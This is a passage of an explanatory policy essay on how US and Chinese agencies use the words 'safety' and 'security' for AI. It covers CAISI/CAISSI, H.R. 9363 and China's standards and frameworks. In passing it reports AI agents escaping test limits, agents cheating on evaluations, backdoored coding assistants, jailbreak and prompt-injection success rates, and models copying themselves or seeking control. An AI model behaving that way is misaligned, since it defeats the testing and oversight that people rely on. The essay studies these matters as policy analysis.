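The government technology news site MeriTalk traces the US AI Safety Institute to President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. The institute's mission was to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it and follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

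The institute worked on national security well before its name changed. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST also said the taskforce would help maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American inventions. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called safe, secure and trustworthy AI "a public safety and national security imperative".

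Some members of Congress were already avoiding the word "safety". In 2024 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, a bill to give the institute a basis in law. Reliability is a narrower idea than safety, since a model that always gave correct instructions for making nerve gas would be reliable but dangerous.

### Vance in Paris, and new wording for researchers

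On 11 February 2025, three days before Peter Kyle announced the British change in Munich, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies, and promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. He also said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and that the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft.

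Vance was therefore using "safety" to mean caution and regulation, though he still treated hostile states as a danger. Officials who shared his view had good reason to drop the word but keep the national security work.

The institute's wording changed before its name did. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had revised its agreement with outside researchers who work with the institute. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them, and asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". The agreement is weaker evidence of what these partners then did than of what the government wanted from them, but it does show that officials objected to more than the institute's name. Kyle had told the British institute not to work on bias, whereas NIST kept the subject and gave it a different political meaning.

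### Lutnick's six duties

Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had for too long used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". So he objected to national security as a pretext for regulation but kept it as the main reason for testing. His complaint about regulation was odd because the institute had no power to regulate.

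The department gave the center six duties, including writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Security here is meant in the computer engineer's sense, which Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute feared Britain would neglect.

The center is also to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may endanger national security. The department told it to focus these tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples are dangers that arise mainly when people misuse a model. The word "demonstrable" sets a standard of evidence. Testers can show that a model finds flaws in software by giving it code to examine. In June 2025 it was harder to show that people might lose control of an AI system, because the argument rested largely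 on forecasts about more capable systems. An official who thought those forecasts speculative could use the word to set the subject aside. The same word could now support taking it up, because OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in 2026 and evaluators no longer need a forecast to show that such a thing can happen.

Two duties concern other countries' AI. One is to compare the capabilities of American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. Much of this is economic intelligence and does not directly protect anyone from harm. The other is to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that changes a system's behavior in response to a trigger. For example, a coding assistant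 might write secure code until a request mentions a particular ministry, and then write code with a security flaw.

Safety researchers also look for covert behaviour in misaligned models. Comparing how a model acts when it seems to be under observation with how it acts otherwise might reveal either a backdoor planted by a foreign engineer or a habit that training produced by accident. But the department limited this duty to adversaries' systems, so it does not cover an American model that conceals something as a result of its training.

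The center must also coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House's science office. TRAINS was already doing much of this.

The center's last duty, which has no counterpart in the British institute's founding paper, is to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. This makes the center an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. The department also described it as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. A body can do both jobs, but finding a serious fault in a leading American model would give foreign governments a reason for the regulation that the center is supposed to resist.

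The department's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. It does not mention accidents, trust, discrimination or loss of control.

### A new mission or the old one

In July 2025, Paulo Carvao called the renaming a pivot between two visions of AI governance, one concerned with long-term risks and public accountability and the other with innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all" (Carvao, 2025). He argued that how we describe institutions reflects how we understand their purpose.

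Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, saw the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes him as welcoming the focus on vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. Carson had a reason to present the change this way, since his organisation wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority, and Republicans would be less likely to fund a relic of the Biden administration.

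Carson was largely right about the testing. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee a week after the announcement that the center would stay where it was and keep working with NIST's other laboratories. TRAINS continued, and by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies. Carvao was right that the department had added purposes unrelated to risk, but he overstated the contrast with the earlier institute, because NIST had justified TRAINS in 2024 partly by the need to preserve American leadership.

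The larger loss was in the center's scope. The "safety and trust" mission was vague, but it gave staff a reason to study a model that misled its users or failed in a hospital. None of the six duties clearly covers this work. MeriTalk took Lutnick to mean that the center would not abandon safety concerns, but his assurance was about security.

People who worried about extreme risks adapted their language. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* warns of catastrophic risks "on a global scale" and calls the government's present capacity insufficient. It proposes a much larger "CAISI+", with specialist staff and high-security computing facilities. Its title takes "reliability" from Obernolte's 2024 bill and adds "security", but leaves out "safety", which was in the institute's original name.

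### What the center has tested

The center's best-known publication of 2025 was an evaluation comparing models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. These tests closely matched the center's duties, since they dealt with an adversary's systems and with attackers who try to subvert them. In 2026 the center also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that June.

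CAISSI worked with Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI, on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, which has 600 questions and was published by Scale in October 2026. The questions are realistic ones about tasks such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds, where the same answer could help a drug maker or a poisoner, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts selected the questions, which Scale keeps private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

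Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. Their answers were correct about half the time, and the best models reached about 67%. The models also often answered questions that they had identified as having possible harmful uses. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she found no such relationship.

Scale asked officials which area of national security to begin with, and they chose chemistry, so misuse was the reason for the project. But the failure that Sehwag described requires no attack, and the person asking may have no bad intentions. The model judges a question to be risky and then ignores that judgement. A test meant to defend against poisoners has therefore produced evidence about whether models act on the dangers they recognise with any user.

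The center has also studied behaviour that no attacker or malicious user causes. Its page under its latest name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research blog article called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". An agent cheats when it passes a test by a route that the testers did not intend, perhaps by finding the answer online instead of working the problem out. Safety researchers study this as a mild form of misalignment, because the agent satisfies the letter of the task but defeats its purpose. A standards laboratory also has reason to care, because a test does not measure what it is supposed to measure if agents cheat.

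"Standards" may therefore leave more room for such work than "security" would. An engineer checking whether a measurement is valid has to examine what a model did, whether or not anyone meant harm. But the center could lose interest once the measurement was sound. Although a repaired test no longer rewards cheating, the agent may be just as willing to take similar shortcuts for a customer. The British institute has told ministers how often a model recognises that it is being tested and how often it misses another model's violations, but none of the American center's six duties requires it to find this out.

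### The NSA gets the most sensitive tests

On 2 June 2026 Trump gave one kind of testing to other agencies. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA to run a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting several officials. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, and others on the process as a whole, but the secretary is not among the officials to be consulted on that decision. The order does not mention the center by name.

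Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump kept the arrangement voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises a licensing requirement. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

The order has both "innovation" and "security" in its title and is almost entirely about cybersecurity. A model qualifies for special attention if it is very good at hacking, so one that was mediocre at hacking but unusually inclined to deceive its operators would not qualify. There is a practical case for having the NSA carry out the strictest scrutiny, since it has expertise and secret information that a standards laboratory lacks. But the NSA's work is foreign intelligence and the defence of government networks, and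 the public will rarely see its findings.

### The text of H.R. 9363

Obernolte introduced a new bill sixteen days later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The House lists four original co-sponsors, including Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat.

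A committee copy of the bill from 16 June, two days before its introduction, contains several names. The short title and the section that creates the center use "Security and Innovation". The heading above that section is "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", the phrase from Obernolte's 2024 bill. A clerical amendment at the end would add the line "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" to the table of contents of an existing law. The name of the committee's computer file also includes "Standards". The contents line is almost certainly a slip from when the drafters replaced "Standards" with "Security", but it suggests that they changed the name without rewriting the bill around it.

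The word "safety" does not appear in the committee copy. The director's first duty is to improve security measures and reduce the risk of misuse, and the drafters name seven threats:

- *Model serialization attacks*, in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model, so that it runs when a user loads the file.
- *Model tampering*, or altering the model itself.
- *Data leakage*, when private information escapes through the system.
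- *Adversarial prompt injection*, as when a web page contains hidden orders for the agent that reads it.
- *Model extraction*, in which someone copies a model's abilities by questioning it many times.
- *Model jailbreaks*, such as the one that testers used on DeepSeek's models.
- *Supply chain attacks*, which corrupt the software, data or components that a developer takes from others.

Of the risks on the list, only data leakage can easily happen without an attacker. For example, a programming error might cause a hospital's chatbot to reveal one patient's records to another. The list would meet Khlaaf's concern, and it is more precise than anything in Lutnick's statement.

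The director's later duties would be broader and include supporting voluntary standards for the "security and reliability" of AI systems, in areas such as robustness and interpretability. Robustness is the ability to keep working properly in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, as when a hospital system reads a scan correctly even though the image is poor. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Researchers hope it will reveal when a model's stated reasons differ from its real ones, which would make it one of the few direct checks for hidden misalignment. The bill lists interpretability beside the security of data centers and hardware, and does not specify which problem it is meant to solve.

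The bill does not name loss of control either, but it would allow the center to study it. The director would evaluate the risks that frontier systems "may pose to national security or economic security", whatever the cause. This would include damage to the economy from a disabled payment network, whether a criminal ordered the attack or an agent acted against its operators' wishes. The director would also assess any "potential security vulnerability, flaw, or malign foreign activity" that results from AI systems, and a misaligned objective is a flaw in the ordinary sense of the word. The director could also examine any other AI system that he or she considered relevant.

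| Subject | Commerce Department's statement, June 2025 | H.R. 9363, committee copy, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Guidelines on security in general | Seven named threats |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks" | Classified and unclassified tests; radiological and nuclear threats added |
| Adversaries' systems | Backdoors, foreign influence, comparison of capabilities | Tests and comparison of capabilities |
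| Unintended failures | No mention | "Reliability", "robustness" and "flaw" |
| Loss of control | No mention | No mention, but the general wording could include it |
| Foreign regulation of American companies | To be resisted | No mention |
| Counterparts abroad | No mention | Cooperation allowed, except with institutes in adversary countries |

The bill would thus widen the center's work while putting a narrower word in its name. The director could comply with the law either by using its general clauses to examine misaligned models or by spending the whole budget on jailbreaks and Chinese systems. The director would also decide on publication, but the center could not make public any information that a company supplies unless the company agrees, and governments could not use that information to regulate the company's related activity. The center would gain no power to make or enforce rules,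 and the section would expire after five years.

Under one provision, the center could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes in other countries, except those in a "foreign adversary", a legal category that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that members agreed much less about the center's funding. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. Babin supported a higher figure but did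 not want the issue to endanger the bill.

As of mid-November, the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after the committee vote. Obernolte has been working on broader bills, including a draft framework with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would make the center permanent and override many state AI laws. He evidently does not object to the word "safety" itself. When he introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a bill to regulate the largest developers, he spoke of "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

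### "Super intelligence", and a center that stopped publishing

The administration changed the center's name again before Congress had settled on one. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

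Its duties hardly changed. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the list of six and made small edits to the references to its own laboratories. The list still includes "demonstrable risks", backdoors and burdensome foreign regulation.

Outside the government, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. People who fear losing control of AI have used the word for decades to describe what they fear. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that under the order SI covers whatever American law already defines as AI, which is broad enough to include a spam filter, and that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The center's name now includes the central term of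 the debate about losing control of AI, although that risk is still not among its duties.

Journalists often still call it a safety body, since "safety" remains the plainest way to tell a general reader what such a body is for. Stanciuc reported the resignation of its director, Chris Fall, under the headline *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, more than a year after "safety" was dropped from the name. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a copy of the Associated Press story of 8 November, calls it the "U.S. center for AI safety" in its headline.

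The Associated Press found that the center was in poor condition to do that job. Officials had hired and fired a director within days in April, and Fall's resignation in July left the head of NIST as acting director. The center had stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. DualChem is not an exception, because Scale published it.

Two former officials also told the agency that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, according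 to ABC News, so even the $20 million in Obernolte's bill would be only roughly a quarter of the British budget.

If Congress passes H.R. 9363, the center's name will include "AI" again. Trump's order applies only as far as the law allows, so a name in a statute would take precedence. The bill would also add the abbreviation "AI" to the government's legal definition of the technology. Giella found in early December that some agencies had never stopped using the abbreviation. Trump said that week that he still preferred "super", but that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

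## China: one word in laws, standards and party documents

*Anquan* covers both safety and security, so translators of Chinese laws, standards and party documents on AI have to choose between the two in English. They have used "safety" for some documents and "security" for others, and sometimes both for the same phrase. Foreign readers then treat the English wording as evidence of what worries the Chinese government.

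### How compounds and context settle the meaning

Readers of Chinese can usually tell what *anquan* means from the word next to it. *Jiaotong anquan* (交通安全), with the word for traffic, is road safety, and *guojia anquan* (国家安全), with the word for the state, is national security. Both terms have fixed English equivalents, so translating them takes little thought.

A single paragraph in a party document shows how widely the meaning of *anquan* can vary. In July 2024 the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party held its Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place about once every five years and sets economic and social policy. Section 51 of the Central Committee's decision, on emergencies and public protection, uses *anquan* seven times, counting the heading. The official translators translated it as follows.

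| Chinese | Pinyin | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 公共安全 | *gonggong anquan* | "public security" |
| 大安全大应急框架 | *da anquan da yingji kuangjia* | "overall safety and emergency response framework" |
| 安全生产 | *anquan shengchan* | "workplace safety" |
| 食品药品安全 | *shipin yaopin anquan* | "food and drug safety" |
| 生物安全 | *shengwu anquan* | "biosafety and biosecurity" |
| 网络安全 | *wangluo anquan* | "cybersecurity" |
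| 人工智能安全 | *rengong zhineng anquan* | "the safety of artificial intelligence" |

The Chinese term for biosafety also covers biosecurity, so the translators used both English words. Biosafety means preventing accidental infections and leaks, while biosecurity means preventing people from stealing germs or releasing them deliberately. AI can also do harm by accident or because someone intends it, but the translators wrote only "safety" for AI.

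"Public security" fits less well. In English it suggests the police, and China's police ministry has that name, but the section is about disasters, factory accidents and contaminated food.

Outside fixed compounds, *anquan* has an even wider range of meanings. Matt Sheehan notes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that in Chinese discussions of AI the word can refer to anything from the cybersecurity of a model to the control of politically sensitive content. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. When the context leaves the meaning unclear, he and some other analysts write "safety/security".

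The words used alongside *anquan* can be ambiguous too. For years party leaders have said AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems, but a foreign engineer might take "controllable" to mean that people can stop the system.

A party study guide to the plenum's decision supports his reading. Study Press' *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* uses the same word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), when it discusses supply chains for chips, machine tools and software, where it means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. Later the guide reports that Xi Jinping, the party's leader, wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and either meaning would fit.

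The phrase "human control" is a much clearer sign than *anquan* of Chinese concern about losing control of AI. Sheehan traces it from ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in 2021 to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Both documents call for AI to remain under human control.

### The plenum's clause on AI

The last clause of section 51 has five parts: *jianli* (建立, establish), *rengong zhineng* (人工智能, artificial intelligence), *anquan*, *jianguan* (监管, supervision and regulation) and *zhidu* (制度, system). The official English is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's translation is more direct: "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

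Both versions use "safety", and they differ mainly over *jianguan*. "Oversight" could mean little more than watching, whereas "regulation" implies enforced rules. The official translators were inconsistent about this word too, translating the *jianguan* of biological risks as "monitoring" earlier in the same paragraph. They also made safety the purpose of the system, whereas the Chinese only names the system's field.

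Sheehan inferred which risks the party had in mind from where the clause appears. It is in the chapter on national security, in a section on public security governance where the party calls for better disaster prevention and relief. AI comes after food, drugs and biological risks, and directly after cybersecurity. He concludes that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural and industrial disasters or public health emergencies. He is confident that it did not mean what chatbots say about politics, because the decision deals with generative AI separately. In Section 40 of the official English text, on governing cyberspace, the party promises better "mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence".

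The argument is good evidence that the clause covers disasters, but weaker evidence that it excludes political content. In Chinese, the call for an AI system is in the same sentence as the call to strengthen cybersecurity, and Chinese regulators treat many issues as cybersecurity. The title of the national standard for testing chatbots for subversive answers begins with "Cybersecurity Technology". The chapter as a whole is about protecting both the state and its citizens.

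The study guide's answer to question 97, on why China needs this regulatory system, explicitly places AI *anquan* within the party's "Overall National Security Outlook", Xi's doctrine that national security extends to many fields beyond defence. The dangers it lists are changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, violations of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. The list does not include machines escaping human control, although the guide mentions security risks that are hard to predict and warns against growth at the expense of safety. Sheehan found a similar list in an official explainer. He also found an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that was closer to Western concerns and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

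The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, translated the same Chinese phrase in question 97 of the guide as "AI safety" in the heading and "AI security" in the answer. The answer mentions Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Chinese text uses *anquan* in the summit's name, which became "AI Security Summit" in the translation.

Chinese legislators later used part of the plenum's wording. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, developing training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and *anquan jianguan*, the pair of words used in the plenum's clause. The article also encourages the use of AI to protect networks. Although it is part of a cybersecurity law, its subjects range from basic research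 to ethics. It gives developers no specific duties and does not name the risks that regulators should monitor.

### The *anquan* assessment and the standard behind it

The rules with practical force are more specific. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, first regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, requiring providers to carry out an *anquan pinggu* (安全评估), which Sheehan translates as a "safety/security evaluation". He writes that its purpose was to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's economic and social rights. In 2023 the regulator extended the requirement to generative AI services that can influence public opinion.

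Companies then needed to know what an assessment should contain. In February 2024, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document on this, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). Its cover has both this English title and a Chinese one. The government expanded the document into a national standard, which was issued in April 2025 and took effect that November. The standard's English title also uses "security".

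Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed the word to "safety" when it translated the standard, so English readers know it as the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). CSET explains in a translator's note that the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

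The standard's contents only partly support this. It lists 31 risks in five groups and requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers them all.

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions for each | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
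| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Damage to physical or mental health, defamation, loss of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The first group must therefore have at least 400 questions, while the risks of inaccurate and useless answers together need only 40. At least 90% of the answers testers sample must be free of all 31 risks. Companies must also filter their training data, and may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. They must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group, and update it every week.

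Companies must also test which questions the model refuses. They need at least 500 questions that it should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and revolutionary martyrs. A model that declined to discuss Chinese politics would therefore fail, because it has to answer these questions without violating core values.

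"Safety" is a reasonable word for the tests of medical accuracy and for answers that damage someone's health, but it is a strange word for subversion, because a user who asks a chatbot to write a separatist pamphlet is acting on purpose and the state wants to protect itself. The engineer's sense of "security" does not fit the pamphlet well either, just as it does not fit a virus that a chatbot writes for a criminal. A Chinese official, however, would see the pamphlet as a threat to national security.

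CSET's translation uses "security" instead of "safety" where the standard deals with attackers and software flaws. Companies must run security audits of open-source components, keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users, check models for backdoors and watch for injection attacks. These duties would be familiar to an American security engineer, and they resemble those that H.R. 9363 would give the American center.

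The 31 risks do not include loss of control, and none specifically concerns help with chemical or biological weapons. A model could pass the question tests by answering every question properly and still copy itself to another server when acting as an agent.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support the registration of AI services with the authorities. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter provisions, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. A related draft on training data treats political content in the same way. CSET reports in its introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* that the draft's definition of safety and security covers people's physical safety, preventing disinformation, and censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule.

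### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 also published the Chinese document that foreign AI safety researchers cite most hopefully, this time with "safety" in the English title. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) came out on 9 September 2024 in Chinese and English. It is non-binding guidance, and its stated aim is to promote consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. The committee may have chosen "security" for a standard aimed at Chinese companies and "safety" for a framework aimed at the world because the readers were different, though it may only have followed the usual titles of cybersecurity standards.

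The first version has two classes of risk. *Inherent* risks come from the technology. They include models that nobody can explain, biased or false output, stolen or altered models, poisoned data and backdoors. *Application* risks come from its use, and TC260 divides them into four kinds:

- *Cyberspace* risks, such as false content, leaked business secrets and automated cyberattacks.
- *Real-world* risks, such as failures in cars or hospitals, crime, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
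- *Cognitive* risks, such as personalised feeds that narrow what people see, and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare".
- *Ethical* risks, such as discrimination and disruption of the social order.

*Anquan* covers accidents, misuse, espionage, censorship and the effects of trade policy. Among AI's inherent risks, TC260 lists the possibility that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software. It would be odd in English to call American export controls an AI safety problem, but the reliability of supplies is a kind of *anquan*.

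"Loss of control" appears in two places, with different meanings. Under real-world risks, it can result from improper use of, or an outside attack on, a system such as a self-driving car. The loss of control that some people fear from superhuman AI comes last on the list, under ethical risks, after changes in views on employment, fertility and education. TC260 warns there that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans".

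The official English also switches between "safety" and "security". The first principle calls for equal emphasis on development and "security", a standard party pairing, while the third is about "AI safety risks". One heading has "safety and security risks". Chinese journalists writing in English have the same difficulty. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a *China Daily* article about the next version, uses the official title with "Safety", but its page also links to an earlier headline about a "security governance framework".

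The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and China's national computer emergency response centre organised it with research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 adds a third class, *derivative* risks, for indirect effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, data centres' electricity use, and AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control.

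The drafters give loss of control more space than before. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), quotes the main passages in Chinese and English. The drafters now say that AI may make sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence, which could lead it to compete with humanity for control. They want to prevent risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity", and they say developers should test regularly for signs that a model could get out of control. Geopolitechs also notes that the document has changed from a declaration of principles to something closer to an operating manual.

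Even the term "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) is wider in Chinese than in English. Framework 2.0 also uses it for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where information escapes control and the danger comes from terrorists who learn from it. The Tsinghua glossary found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI and proposed one. It defines a system as out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Under the first condition, which is close to what English-speaking researchers call misalignment, a model that pursued the wrong goal would count as out of control even if its operators could switch it off at any moment.

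### Frontier risks or political control

Foreign researchers have drawn different conclusions from China's documents on *anquan*. Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer think the government increasingly takes the most serious risks into account. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they compare the two versions of the framework and find much more on catastrophic risks in the second. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and says people must keep the power to make final decisions. The drafters propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the attention to existential risks was among the most important changes.

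Sheehan and Singer also argue that the drafters were writing mainly for Chinese officials and companies. The government released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. The first version had already led to national standards, including some on labelling AI-generated content. A domestic audience makes the passages on loss of control better evidence of what officials think, because in a mostly diplomatic document they could be there to please foreigners.

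Sheehan also pointed to scientists in the earlier essay. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University whom policymakers consult, has signed international warnings about extreme risks. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has lectured the party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would end in catastrophe by default. Sheehan thinks senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate.

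Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, distrusts this optimism. In July 2025, before Framework 2.0, he argued against the idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging. Singer had found "strong similarity" between the two communities in a pledge that 17 Chinese companies made in December 2024. Its Chinese title is *rengong zhineng anquan chengnuo* (人工智能安全承诺), and its English version uses both words, "AI safety and security". Colville pointed out that ten of the signatories had contributed to the national standard. He inferred that they understood the pledge as the standard does, with the party's political security first and the safety of users second.

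He supported this with sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped to write. In these, advocating human rights can threaten state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as undermining national unity. He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named no programmes and praised the government's work. Alibaba's recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. The test was small, but the answers are what we would expect from the standard.

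Colville argues that this control is itself one of the dangers some AI safety researchers describe. Benjamin Hilton, whom he cites, includes among the catastrophic risks of AI that it could help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. On this view, a Chinese company that passes its *anquan* assessment may have made that risk worse.

The two sides disagree more about which documents matter than about the facts. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change. Colville does not deny that Chinese scientists worry about catastrophe, and thinks foreign scientists are right to talk to them. He gives more weight to what companies must do, while the Carnegie researchers give more to what officials may require next. For 2025 Colville has the stronger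 case, since a company had to meet the standard's political tests and could ignore the framework. But the shared word proves neither argument. It let officials add loss of control to their plans without renaming anything, and it also lets them report progress on *anquan* when only censorship has improved.

In 2026 Sheehan suggested an order of events that would fit both views. He said the party tends to deal with a new technology in three steps, which he called control, harness and govern. It first limits the effects on speech, as it did with AI between 2021 and 2023, then spreads the technology through the economy, and only afterwards takes on the wider social effects. If so, political content came first because the party usually starts there, and attention to the wider effects may follow. There is still little evidence that it will. When Sheehan asked people involved in Framework 2.0 what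 its new passages on safety meant, they said the issues were on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about them. TC260's field has since gained a working group for technical standards on AI *anquan*, led by Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, who has argued publicly for shifting research towards safety. If that group writes tests for deception or self-copying, and regulators make companies pass them, that will be much better evidence for the optimists' view than a framework can provide.

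### Which word the two governments used in 2026

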